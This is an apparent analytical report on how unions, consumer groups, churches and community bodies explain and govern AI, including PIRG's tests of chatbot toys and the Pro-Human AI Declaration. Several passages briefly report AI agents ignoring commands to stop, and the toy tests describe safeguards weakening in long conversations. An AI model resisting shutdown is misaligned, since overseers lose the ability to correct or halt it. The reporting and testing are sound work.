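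Like the Quebec asbestos miners, members of the building trades unions earn their living from the thing in dispute, although they also pay electricity bills and some live near the sites. Their unions' assurances that data centres are harmless should therefore count for little, but residents should take it very seriously if the unions ever warn against a project that would employ their members. Labor Notes reports that a few senior officers have begun to compromise, which is worth watching for the same reason.

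### The teachers' AI academy

The AFT announced its National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025, with $23 million in funding over five years. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) lists $12.5 million from Microsoft, $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources from OpenAI, and $500,000 from Anthropic. CBS News reported that Anthropic's sum was for the first year only. The union hopes to train 400,000 teachers, which works out at less than $60 each.

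Gecker describes a three-hour Saturday workshop in San Antonio where about 50 educators produced lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two tools designed for schools. One teacher left with a plan for illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish, and another said she could not go back to teaching without AI. The union says that educators design and lead the courses, which use tools from several companies and cover safety and privacy, and that it owns the material.

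Critics doubt this is enough. Robin Lake, who directs an education research centre, pointed out that the companies have a stake in the outcome. firstfish's *An Uncomfortable Union* argues that the union is taking money from companies that ultimately want to replace teachers. Weingarten answers that schools need the training and nobody else offered to pay. She said the union approached the companies.

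The money has not stopped the union from taking positions its funders probably dislike. According to AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, its July 2026 convention voted to oppose student-facing AI in elementary schools and to seek a tax on AI profits and data centres. The union's New York City branch supports the city's one-year ban on most pupils' use of AI. But the convention's resolution also calls for research on AI "free from corporate influence or industry funding" while promoting the academy as a trusted source of research and training. It is hard to see why the funding would matter for other research but not for the academy's.

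The funding could affect what the courses emphasise even if no company ever sees the syllabus, because workshops on what five products can do will tend to produce users of those products. Teachers in San Antonio were enthusiastic about the tools, but that does not show they learned to recognise a wrong answer. The union could test this by giving teachers flawed AI lesson plans before and after a course and counting how many faults they catch.

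In September 2026 Microsoft, the academy's largest funder, signed a binding 30-page agreement with it on the privacy and safety standard that the union had announced. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Microsoft may not train its models on data from students or teachers, except for some safety data. It must report breaches within 72 hours, give families plain-language guides to its tools, and keep chatbots that simulate relationships out of the products. It may still use data stripped of names to "improve products", and Sparks notes that researchers have often re-identified people from such data.

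The guides would require the vendor to explain its systems directly to families, which the Kaiser agreement does not do for patients. But Microsoft, which signed with the academy, supplies more than half of the academy's announced funding, and it is unclear whether the academy would take its main funder to court. Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic were still going on in September.

### Beyond the bargaining table

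Unions talk about many AI risks that they could not settle by bargaining with an employer. In its June resolution, the AFL-CIO names discriminatory pricing, surveillance, threats to privacy and damage to democracy, as well as job losses. The teachers' resolution covers deepfakes, AI in warfare and chatbots that simulate friendship with children.

Both resolutions leave out the risk of misaligned models, which act against instructions. The dangers they describe come from companies, employers and governments that use AI badly, while the AI itself does roughly what its owners want. Weingarten's December statement on loss of control went further, but a president's statement is not training material for members. On misalignment, unions seem to be following a public debate that others started.

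Some of the warnings also repeat one another. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026) describes the dangers in much the same words as the AFL-CIO does, and includes an identical sentence about whom the economy should work for. State bodies can reasonably borrow from their national federation, but a member who reads both gets only one opinion from them.

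Unions warn more loudly about AI when members' jobs are at stake, and those warnings are easier to check. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, say robotaxis and driverless trucks put the public at risk and want to keep them off the road unless a human safety operator is on board. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) also quotes the companies' reply that human drivers cause too many deaths and injuries to justify keeping them once the machines are safer. The Teamsters have an obvious reason to raise false alarms, but crash records can settle much of this dispute, whereas no comparable public record exists for AI agents that disobey.

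Unions could help create a record of AI agents ignoring commands to stop. In a hospital or a payroll office, such an agent is a workplace hazard, and a contract could require the employer to log these incidents and show the log to the union, much as employers now have to hand over data sheets on chemicals. Kaiser's promise of an "ability to intervene" would mean more if staff could see how often intervening had failed. The AFL-CIO already asks for a worker voice in AI research and development, and logs from thousands of workplaces would let workers tell developers things they do not already know.

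## What consumer groups, community technologists and religious bodies are doing about AI

A consumer group can buy an AI product and test it, whereas a union needs an employer's cooperation or a contract clause to learn how often a workplace system fails. U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades, and for most of that time it focused on choking and lead. In 2025 it also bought toys containing chatbots.

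### The teddy bear test

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes four toys that cost between $97 and $199: Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore firm FoloToy; and Robot MINI, which could not stay online long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three where to find knives, matches and pills, and brought up drugs, sex, violence and religion. They also checked what the toys recorded, what parents could control, and how the toys reacted when the user wanted to leave; Miko once looked frightened and shook its head. Grok joined in a nearby conversation uninvited.

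Conversation length made the biggest difference. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its models' safeguards can weaken over long exchanges, so the researchers ran some conversations for ten minutes and others for up to an hour. In short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided questions on mature topics. In long ones, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up practices the researchers had not mentioned. Miko was safer partly because it kept almost no memory of what the user had just said.

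The test shows what the toys can do, but not how often a child would encounter that behavior. The toys' answers to the same question varied, and the report presents its transcripts only as a sample. It also acknowledges that a child is unlikely to ask the researchers' questions. Like a crash test, the test is harsher than ordinary use but still useful if buyers understand that.

U.S. PIRG Education Fund's message to the public was simpler than its findings. Its email to supporters, *Toys with AI inside* (2025), introduced "the teddy bear that will teach your kids how to strike a match". The bear, Kumma, did give step-by-step instructions, but only while running a model from the French company Mistral, which a user has to select, and it added that matches are for grown-ups. In its default setting it told the researchers where to find matches. The email was not false, but a parent who read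 only the email would misunderstand what had gone wrong and which company's model was involved.

Before publication, OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to keep minors safe, and that it monitors for violations. About a week after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. Neither company disputed the findings, which is decent evidence that they were right. The episode also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had missed a product whose problems a few researchers could find by spending $99.

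PIRG went back a year later, in 2026, and tested seven toys to see whether the fixes had worked. Few intermediaries do this. The table combines its results, as reported in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026), with a list of the brands that Amazon later removed.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 | On the list of brands Amazon removed |
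|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear | Explicit in long conversations | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones | No |
| Alilo bunny | Explicit answers | Explicit answers again, and said where to find knives and bleach | Yes |
| GoLabs panda | Not tested | Explicit answers, and a ten-point list of places to find knives | Yes |
| Miko 3 | Mostly sent the child to an adult, but sometimes resisted goodbyes | Resisted goodbyes less, and parents could switch the chatbot off | Yes |
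| Curio rocket | Refused most dangerous questions, but listened constantly | Still listened whenever it was on | Yes |

Kumma's improvement shows that a toymaker can fix the problem. Alilo promised a rigorous review after the 2025 test, but its bunny failed again. PIRG's warnings are more informative because it also reports when a toy improves.

### From the test to the shops

Within days of PIRG's 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys it had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts, including the advocacy group Fairplay, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys to under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as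 three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

Tangermann (2026) reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that by 2 December Amazon was well on the way to removing most of the AI-powered toys. Amazon now says that brands need advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. eBay had not done the same.

It is unclear how much of this the campaign caused. NBC News had run its own tests and found a plush cat that would describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. California's governor had signed a four-year ban on selling such toys for under-16s, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's five-year ban, for children aged 12 and under, starts in February. Amazon would soon have had to act in two large states anyway. Wider alarm about chatbots and teenagers helped those laws pass, and PIRG's 2025 findings may have helped too.

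Amazon removed AI toys that had done fairly well in PIRG's tests along with those that had failed, and Miko says PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Fairplay wants all AI toys taken off sale, even those that answer appropriately, because it thinks young children need human company. That position is reasonable, but it rests on concerns about attachment and development that testing a toy's answers cannot settle. PIRG says the long-term effects are unknown.

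Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, gives parents choosing a present more practical help. It advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution for those aged six to 12. In its poll, 56 percent of parents said they did not want an AI toy to act as a companion, and 22 percent said they did.

Nobody outside Amazon yet knows what its new approval process for toys checks, and Fairplay has asked the company to make the process transparent. A private standard might keep bad toys out as well as a public one like Euro NCAP's, but outsiders could not tell if it stopped working.

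The tests also had less effect on the developers than on the toymakers. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use ChatGPT, and PIRG asked in 2025 why other companies could build its models into products for three-year-olds. A year later, the coalition's letter still described a plush bunny for ages three and up that could connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI had enforced a rule against one customer, but it still seems to let toymakers use models built for adults.

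### Technologists who answer to a community

Community technologists mostly get less press coverage than PIRG, but they can work on a problem for years. The Detroit Community Technology Project trains residents as "digital stewards" who build and maintain wireless networks for their neighbours, in a city where many homes had no internet connection. It has also explained police surveillance to them. From 2016 Detroit's police linked cameras at petrol stations and shops to their headquarters, and in 2017 they bought facial recognition software without first adopting a public policy on its use. In June 2019 the project published a plain-language critique of the camera programme.

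That September the city's police board limited the software to still images and to investigations of violent crimes and home invasions. The project's activists had wanted a ban. They were not solely responsible for the limits, since Georgetown University researchers had exposed the software contract a few weeks before the critique appeared and civil liberties groups were also campaigning. Four months after the vote, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom the software had wrongly matched to a shoplifter. The faulty search predated the new policy, but the policy did not stop the arrest. A legal settlement in 2024 barred the police from arresting people based solely on a facial recognition result.

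Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds its own speech recognition software. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record phrases to train the software, and about 2,500 people produced more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. A commercial data company would have struggled to match this, because the speakers already listened to the station. Te Hiku then turned down offers for the data. It releases its work under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which means that it looks after the recordings on behalf of the people who made them and expects any use to benefit Māori.

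This is close to the top of Arnstein's ladder, since the community's own institution decides what to collect, what to build and who may use it. But it has no control over data outside its own archive. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, learned some Māori from audio on the open web, and Te Hiku objected but could not get the language removed from the model. A small language community can probably govern a good model of its own more easily than influence a large one.

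Groups that explain data centres to residents often have to find out what is on the site first. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines near a mostly Black neighbourhood already heavily polluted by industry. The mayor said in 2025 that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, but aerial thermal images commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 33 giving off heat. Memphis Community Against Pollution, a local group, used such evidence at public meetings, where residents could understand the images without training in air quality. In July 2025, after the true number had become public, the county allowed 15 turbines, despite opposition from residents who wanted none.

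### What a public register tells an outsider

Some governments publish details of the algorithms they use so that outsiders don't have to investigate for themselves. The Dutch national register, for example, aims to inform citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether one Dutch city's register worked for these groups. The study gives the city a fictitious name.

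The register listed 18 algorithms in use and two the city had retired. The researchers chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers wrote to match the law, and does not learn from data. A caseworker makes the final decision.

Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman (an official who handles complaints against the city) and two from civil society groups that work on digital rights and open government. Six of them joined one of two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders. The researchers had drawn a map of Avola and the bodies around it, mostly from the register, and asked each person to correct it, add to it and mark what it left unexplained.

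The civil society staff asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments, when, and for which version of the software, because the register recorded only that the assessments existed. They also asked whether the error reports sent to the developer described individual cases or were just technical logs. The ombudsman's staff cared more about how a citizen experiences the system. One of them said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and another pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

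The researchers then used the maps for a type of safety analysis that engineers developed for aviation and energy. It starts from a loss to prevent, here a wrongful refusal of benefits, and works through how each safeguard could fail. Suppose a citizen's record is out of date and Avola recommends refusal. The caseworker can overrule it but may be short of time, and may have to justify doing so to quality checkers. If the citizen complains, the complaint ends up with the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody adds the complaints together, nobody notices that the error is recurring, and the developer never corrects it. The ombudsman can then ask how the city tested the software against the law, but the answer is not in the city's paperwork.

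De Troya and colleagues present this as a possibility, and they found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the city let them read its internal rights assessment, which included a question about how it measured errors. The city had answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A staff member attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise and resources.

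The register raised more questions than it answered for both groups of outsiders. The study covered only eight participants and one tool, which is a small basis for judging registers in general. But the participants were legal and policy advisers and professional complaint handlers, and a benefit claimant would probably get less out of the register than they did. No claimants took part, so the study doesn't show what they would have asked.

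Auditors in Rotterdam had already concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Some critics propose writing registers for watchdogs and ombudsmen instead of the public, which seems sensible. Those readers could use a rights assessment and an error rate, and explain both to claimants. Dutch ombudsmen, unlike civil society groups, can compel a city to cooperate with an investigation. But neither can pass on an error rate that the city never recorded, and a freedom of information request would not produce one. The Kaiser unions also have no right to error rates.

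### The Pope's letter and the Baptists' news

Religious bodies have established teaching about what people owe one another, though they rarely test products or map software. The most prominent example is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or papal teaching letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is dated 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial workers that began modern Catholic social teaching. The new letter opens with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city.

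The encyclical calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. Its section titles mostly concern what people do to one another with technology: unemployment, dependence and social control, new forms of slavery, weapons, and damage to truth and democracy. None refers to AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. A Catholic who uses the letter as a guide to AI risk would therefore think first about power and work, much as a union member would.

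The letter's principles for who should decide include subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that a higher authority should not take over what a smaller body can do for itself, but should help when the smaller body cannot. Applied to AI, this would let a school decide how its pupils use a tutoring program and leave AI weapons to governments and treaties. The principle does not clearly settle who should decide how a chatbot that serves a billion people behaves, because no small body can. The letter also discusses the common good and multilateral diplomacy at length, and a Catholic could use either to argue for international rules on such chatbots.

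An encyclical reaches most Catholics only if bishops, priests and teachers pass it on, and they do not always do so. After Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment, Sabrina Danielsen and colleagues at Creighton University examined more than 12,000 columns that American bishops had written for diocesan publications between 2014 and 2019. Fewer than 1 percent mentioned climate change. AI has so far divided American Catholics politically less than climate has, so *Magnifica Humanitas* may fare better. Dioceses also run thousands of schools that must set rules on AI, which gives them a practical reason to consult it. Counting homilies, diocesan columns and school policies over the next few years would show whether parishioners hear about it.

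Protestant churches have no pope, so they issue their messages in other ways. In June 2023, delegates from Southern Baptist churches passed a resolution asking leaders in government and industry to develop and use AI with care. Unlike an encyclical, the resolution needed the delegates' approval, although few churchgoers will have read either kind of text. *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, from a smaller Christian initiative, begins with a verse from the Epistle of James and asks signatories to affirm that technology should serve humanity. The organisers keep the wording in a public repository, where anyone can review it.

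On 3 December the independent site Baptist News Global published *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026), a two-minute article reporting that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had stopped selling new AI toys for children. This claim was broader than both an earlier local report, which said the three had pulled the products PIRG flagged, and Walmart's own statement that it blocks AI toys that fail its certification requirements. A churchgoer might conclude that the problem was over, or that all such toys were equally bad. Still, the article named the two worst toys in the test, the panda and the bunny, in the middle of the Christmas shopping season, and some of its readers may never look at a consumer group's report.

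AI developers have begun to seek advice from religious bodies as well as inform them, and Anthropic has met religious scholars. Churches and other religious groups have also joined campaigns on AI alongside people they usually oppose.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest of these campaigns is a declaration that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, helped coordinate. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), participants wrote it in several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. They published it on 4 March 2026 with supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. By 5 December, 908 people and 313 organisations had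 signed it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes 33 demands. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Powerful systems would need an off-switch. Chatbots, like drugs, would have to pass tests before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work would need a label. Executives could face criminal penalties for banned systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. AI systems could not become legal persons.

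The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says in its ratified text that signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so signing does not commit anyone to all of them. That wording probably explains how Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could both sign. It also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signatory would support. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed, although in 2025 his team set out to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

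The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American union federation, attached its own statement. It supports the spirit of the principles but says that work must be central to any debate on AI, and that nobody should concede that AI's adoption is inevitable. The statement is more useful to union members than the federation's name on a list, because it shows where the federation's priorities differ from those of its allies.

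The declaration mostly speaks for the members of the bodies that signed it and does little to inform them. Each demand takes a sentence or two and comes without reasons, evidence or drawbacks. One says that AI must not be "designed" so that it can resist shutdown. But some AI agents have ignored commands to stop even though no engineer designed them to. The declaration doesn't explain the harder problem, which is that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. Nor does it explain how long drug-style testing might delay a useful chatbot, or who would pay for the testing.

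The institute's account of the drafting mentions workshops and the meeting in New Orleans, but no vote by the members of any organisation. Its evidence of public support is Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, three weeks after the ratification and too late to shape the text. The poll asked voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80 percent chose human control with strong oversight and 10 percent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Neither option suited someone who wanted human control with only light regulation. The poll is fair evidence that the declaration's general direction is popular, but it gives little reason to think people had weighed what the declaration asks for. The institute also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, which may raise support further without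 adding much understanding.

The declaration makes public consent a condition for building superintelligence but does not specify what would count as consent. Agreeing with a sentence in a poll would be weak consent to something that important.

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four frameworks for teaching people about AI, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four mostly train people to use AI carefully, by checking its answers and protecting their privacy. They give little space to how developers choose training data or how citizens could take part in governing the systems. Lund and Teel attribute this to such courses typically being written by the people who build AI, but none of the bodies behind these four frameworks sells AI models. A simpler explanation is that careful use is easier to teach and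 test. PIRG's advice to parents has a similar limit, because it helps them choose or avoid a toy but gives them no part in deciding what a model may say to a child.

An organisation that signed the declaration could do better by discussing one of its demands in depth with its members. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, could put the proposal on testing chatbots to its branches, with sample conversations, an estimate of the delay testing would cause, and a developer and a child psychiatrist to answer questions. Some teachers would decide that the delay was worth it, and others would want exceptions for tools their pupils rely on. The union could not have learned this about its members by signing the declaration.

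## How much trust, reach and independence these bodies have

A union that wants to put a hard question about AI to its members needs them to believe what it tells them. It is hard to find out whether they would, because pollsters who ask Americans whom they trust on AI rarely offer unions, churches or consumer groups as an answer.

### Whom people trust on AI

Public trust in the usual authorities on AI is low. Most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest (Johnson, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, 2026). In an October poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But the same respondents had little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is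 moving too fast*, 2026).

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) has the most detailed question about who should step in. In 2,036 interviews in the United States in August and September 2025, it asked how much people trusted each of several groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The figures are the percentages who answered "a lot" or "some".

| | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
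|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, including those from public interest groups | 56 | 56 | 59 | 48 |
| Companies developing AI | 50 | 55 | 50 | 41 |
| Federal agencies | 42 | 50 | 40 | 33 |

Independent experts lead industry by only six points in Americans' trust, and by one point among Republicans, although Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, concluded that Americans trust such experts "far more" than government or industry. The survey also listed non-profits (51 percent) but did not name unions, clergy or consumer groups. Respondents who chose independent experts might have been picturing a professor, a union economist or a product-safety engineer.

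The AFL-CIO did ask about unions in an April 2026 poll of 1,164 registered voters, including extra union members, conducted by David Binder Research. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that 38 percent rated unions positively on AI and jobs and 12 percent negatively. Positive ratings were 17 percent for Democrats, 10 percent for Republicans and 6 percent for employers. The AFL-CIO's press release, *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, says that working people "overwhelmingly trust unions", but half of the voters rated unions neither positively nor negatively. The release also calls unions the most credible messenger on AI for workers, but the question it describes was about who is most likely to protect workers from harm. A worker could easily trust her union to fight for her job and still doubt its explanation of how an AI model works.

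That poll compared unions with parties and employers, which were weak competition, and not with scientists, doctors or regulators. The federation's other surveys have the same problem. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* summarises one in which voters trusted labor far more than employers or Silicon Valley billionaires. An earlier survey of 2,473 workers, in a presentation by the transit workers' union ATU, asked how much they trusted various groups "overall". Among workers who trusted neither party, 51 percent trusted unions. That is fairly good evidence that unions can reach people whom politicians can't, but it isn't about AI.

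According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, survey results on AI depend heavily on how questions are framed. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 61 percent trusted close friends and family and 16 percent trusted AI when the poll paired the two. But in AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), only 12 percent of 1,036 adults said they were very likely to believe information because friends and family thought it was true, compared with 49 percent if scientists had verified it. People may look to family for comfort but prefer to get facts from scientists. Neither poll included unions or consumer groups as options, and only the first mentioned clergy, as one of the jobs people least want AI to take over.

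Outside the United States the evidence is thinner. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online survey of about 1,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States, concluded that people prefer to learn the benefits of AI from peers and their own experience rather than from leaders. This is encouraging for intermediaries, but Edelman is a public relations firm, and its advice is about winning acceptance of AI, which a good intermediary would sometimes want to prevent.

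Two other results suggest that much about AI still needs explaining. In August 2026, 59 percent of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024, but Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew. In a September poll of 1,502 voters, AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about, though they agreed that the public should decide its future (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*). A political group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll. People seem to want a say in AI without spending much time on it, which is a reason to have intermediaries but also a reason to doubt that many people will attend their meetings.

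### Members, and people who belong to nothing

In August 2026, 71 percent of Americans approved of unions, including 52 percent of Republicans, but only 17 percent lived in a union household, according to Gallup (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *2026 Labor Day Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 43 percent of non-union workers would vote for a union. The institute, which receives union money, also reports in *May Day then and now* that the number of workers with union representation rose by 463,000 in 2025, to a 16-year high. Even so, only about one in ten American employees is a union member, half the share in the early 1980s, compared with about two-thirds of employees in Denmark and Sweden.

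According to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*, the federation represents nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions. The government counted only 14.3 million employed union members nationwide in 2024, including some in unions outside the federation, so the AFL-CIO figure presumably includes retirees and others. Software still affects retirees' bank loans and hospital stays, but they cannot describe what it does at work today.

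Religious bodies have far more members. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion baptised members. The Southern Baptist Convention reported 12.7 million in 2024, but only about 4.3 million attended worship in a typical week, which is a better guide to how many people a sermon could reach. In 2020, 47 percent of American adults said they belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque. If belonging to a congregation were unrelated to living in a union household, roughly 44 percent of adults would do neither.

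Many of the people most exposed to AI probably have no organisation to represent them, or have one that covers the wrong part of their lives. Freelance illustrators and app-based drivers mostly cannot bargain collectively. Benefit claimants are subject to the same software but rarely meet, and some would rather not tell anyone that they claim. Children use chatbots but cannot join these organisations, so parents, teachers and consumer groups have to speak for them. A Catholic home-care worker may hear about the dignity of work at church without anyone telling her how her scheduling app ranks her.

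### Activists without an organisation

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) is about people who influence AI systems without any contract covering those systems, such as a volunteer whose moderation of an online forum ends up as training data. It draws on 12 interviews of about an hour each, with three data workers, three activists, three researchers and three developers. Ajmani and colleagues argue that meaningful participation has three steps, each depending on the one before: knowing what is going on, agreeing to it, and being able to change it.

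Sabrina (a pseudonym) moderates a forum as a volunteer. She is also a researcher, so she knows that language models train on the forum's content, which many of her fellow moderators do not know. Her knowledge gives her no influence, because she can withdraw only by leaving a community she cares about.

Two of the activists started out as workers. Katie labelled images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, until a job tagging photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. Fiona became a content moderator after seeing some sample material, then ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She later set up a support group for other refugee moderators who had nightmares and suicidal thoughts. Ajmani and colleagues call such people unsupported activists because they have to speak out while already overburdened. Katie and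 Fiona both valued invitations to tell their stories at research conferences. British union safety representatives, by comparison, are paid for the time they spend in the role.

Kayla, another activist, questioned the emphasis on teaching people about AI. She said nobody has to be an expert on kitchen appliances, because regulators and companies are responsible for making them safe. This is a serious objection to relying on intermediaries, and it seems right about plain defects. For example, a teddy bear that did not discuss sex would have been better than any explanation to parents. The objection is less convincing about choices such as whether a chatbot should answer carers' questions about medicines, because a regulator would also need to know what carers want.

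The researchers and developers described themselves as brokers, and they did this well when they could meet people. Sean was building an AI tool for farmers, who feared it would disrupt their work. He brought in agricultural extension workers to mediate, asked the farmers what they needed, and revised the tool after the farmers had tried it. Maddie trains models on public data sets and cannot meet the people who wrote the data. She publishes articles explaining language models but finds the effort "hollow" because she cannot know whether the articles reach them. Spencer, who develops tools for public services, wanted longer projects because building understanding took so long.

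Bodies with a standing membership could solve part of Maddie's problem, because a writers' union already has its members' addresses and an annual meeting. The study does not show how common any of these experiences are. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, which would miss people who had given up. They also count themselves among the well-intentioned practitioners, the type that looks best in the interviews.

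### A seat on the standards committee

Some intermediaries already have an official role in AI governance. The EU's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms, and JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, is writing the technical detail. Companies that follow the committee's standards are presumed to comply with the law, so the committee will in practice decide much of what "human oversight" of a hiring system requires, for example.

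Three organisations represent civil society on JTC 21, the European committee that drafts AI standards, according to *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique on seminars with more than 60 experts. They are ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers and ECOS for the environment. None is a religious body or patient group. The ETUC's member unions have about 45 million members, most of whom have probably never heard of the committee. The EU subsidises the three organisations' standards work, but national standards bodies hold the formal vote on European standards. This roughly matches "placation" on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where participants can advise but others decide.

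Other groups could in theory take part through experts' working groups or their national standards body. Participants in the seminars said that the selection process was unclear and that it helped to know the chair of a working group. The work is also slow and technical. A large company can assign an engineer to read drafts, while a small charity would have to take someone off its helpline. The charity may also have a good lawyer but nobody who understands the software, or the reverse. The number of AI standards has risen sharply since 2018, so even groups that get in must choose which drafts to read.

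Public consultations are easier to enter, but the questionnaires can run to dozens of pages, and policymakers seldom tell respondents what they did with the answers. Renaissance Numérique recommends dedicated funds for civil society and a duty to respond to contributions. This duty would cost little and would let a group find out whether its input had any influence before it spent another month on the next questionnaire.

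### Who pays

Most groups that work on AI full time depend on a fairly small set of donors. Renaissance Numérique analysed a Stanford database of 130 non-commercial organisations working on "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI. The 20 most common funders included Google, Microsoft and IBM as well as large foundations. Very few of the 130 represented people in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Stanford's researchers gathered most of the data in 2023, before much of the current funding arrived.

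The teachers' AI academy is a large example of company money going to a membership organisation. OpenAI has spread its money more widely through a $50 million fund it created in 2025 for American non-profits and community groups. That December it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them. Applicants needed annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, so the average grant of about $195,000 equals 2 percent of a year's budget for the largest eligible group and 39 percent for the smallest. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients may spend the money on criticising OpenAI, but a group that has used it to hire staff and hopes for a second grant may be reluctant to do so.

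Foundations offer an alternative. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. But foundations have priorities too. Renaissance Numérique counted 21 organisations in the Stanford database that it links to effective altruism and longtermism, movements that give great weight to risks to humanity's long-term future. It objected that their funders draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Funders do influence which risks people hear about, but a foundation that funds only work on discrimination also narrows that range. Renaissance Numérique's description of the long-term risks as speculative is also less convincing now that AI agents have ignored commands to stop.

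Foundations also tend to pay for projects rather than an organisation's running costs. This matters a lot for translation, because a group that loses its AI specialist when a project ends has to start again. Government money can be steadier, but some governments use it to control groups, and EU grants come with paperwork that many find burdensome.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies' donations have changed what groups say about AI, but Bertrand and colleagues' study of corporate gifts to non-profits is still the best reason to expect some effect. The best-known case in technology is New America, a Washington think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family foundation. In 2017 it parted with Barry Lynn's team shortly after Lynn had praised a European fine on Google. New America's president denied that Google was the reason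 and said Lynn had been uncooperative with colleagues. The timing is suspicious, but outsiders cannot establish why New America parted with the team.

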